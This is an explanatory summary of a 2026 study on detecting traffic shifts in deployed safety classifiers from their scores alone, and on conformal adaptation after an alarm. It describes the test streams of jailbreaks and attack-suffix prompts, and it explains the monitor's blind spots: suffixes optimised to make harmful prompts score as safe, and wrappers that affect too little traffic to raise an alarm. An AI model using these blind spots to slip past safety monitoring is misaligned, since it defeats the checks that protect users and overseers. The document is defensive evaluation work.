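Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether a program can detect changed traffic from scores alone, without labels. The study dates from June 2026, and the figures here come from its corrected version of October. The program keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and compares them with an equally large reference sample from the start of the stream. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

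D = the largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)| over all scores x,

where each F is the share of scores at or below x. D is 0 if the two samples have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. The alarm level came from 50 streams without any change.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other collections: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, long texts with a harmful passage, public jailbreaks, and prompts with attack suffixes. With four classifiers, 20 random seeds and two window sizes, this gave 800 streams. Leong counted a detection if the alarm sounded after the change and did not sound on a matching stream with no change. This happened in 694 cases, or 86.8%. Every changed stream eventually set off the alarm, so the other 106 cases failed because of false alarms before the change, on the unchanged stream, or both.

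| Classifier | False alarms on unchanged streams | Average delay, by type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 25–35 requests |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 28–94 requests |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 28–86 requests |
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 24–37 requests |

The average delay was 39.7 requests with the smaller window and 45.6 with the larger one. Llama Guard 3 took longest on Singlish. The two guard models had long delays on paraphrases and short ones on attack suffixes, while DeBERTa showed the opposite pattern, so one alarm setting may not suit every classifier.

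These results are encouraging for sudden, complete changes, but real changes are rarely so abrupt. In these tests, all requests after the switch came from the new collection, and most were harmful. In a simulation where only some requests changed, 20% of them had to change for the program to detect it at least 80% of the time. The false-alarm rates are for streams of 500 requests, so a service with a million requests a day would go through 2,000 streams and could get between 40 and 190 false alarms daily.

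One part of the study accidentally resembles a formatting test. The software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text, which cut 200 of the 300 long texts down to harmless wrapper text. The program detected this collection after 25 to 47 requests on average. Benign wrapper text can evidently change scores enough to cause an alarm, though the other 100 texts still had at least part of their harmful passage.

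This program could miss a wrapper that affects little of the traffic but substantially raises the overall FPR. If a wrapper raises 10% of benign scores by one standard deviation, it nearly triples the overall FPR at a cutoff set for a 0.1% FPR, but D is only about 0.04. Two windows of 100 scores often differ by up to 0.19 by chance. Comparing windows of 100,000 scores would reduce the chance difference to about 0.006, and monitoring each source separately would make the affected scores easier to detect.

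Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also trigger the alarm. When Leong mixed general chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, the false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm on the same kind of mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

The program did worst when scores moved towards "safe". Leong streamed 22 harmful prompts whose suffixes had been optimised to evade DeBERTa, which scored most of them at about 0.01, like harmless text. The program missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, but the runs reused the same few prompts, so this isn't a reliable estimate of the miss rate. Still, no monitor that uses only the scores can detect harmful requests that score exactly like benign ones.

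Leong also tested an automatic response to an alarm. It uses conformal prediction to give each input a set of plausible labels, and abstains unless the set contains exactly one. The set is meant to include the true label 90% of the time. After an alarm, the method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. It estimates resemblance by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones by their activations. Every weight is limited to between 0.1 and 10.

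This adaptation failed for three of the four classifiers. Each input had hundreds or thousands of activation values, and there were only a few hundred inputs, so the second classifier could separate the calibration examples from the new traffic perfectly. It scored every calibration example as completely unlike the new traffic and gave each one the minimum weight of 0.1, and because the weights were equal, they changed almost nothing. On paraphrased prompts, the share of Llama Guard 3's label sets that included the true label had fallen from 89% to 17.5%, and the adaptation raised it only to 19%. For DeBERTa, the one classifier without this problem, the share rose from 39.5% to 78.5%.

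Compressing the activations to 32 values before comparing them raised the share on public jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 89.5% for ShieldGemma, but Leong didn't measure this recovery on the other collections. The calibration examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test mixed a change of style with a change of class. Leong didn't record how often the method abstained either, and a method that abstains on everything can include the true label every time. Until someone measures the abstention rate, an alarm is better used to prompt labeling recent requests and repeating the crossed test than to change decisions automatically.
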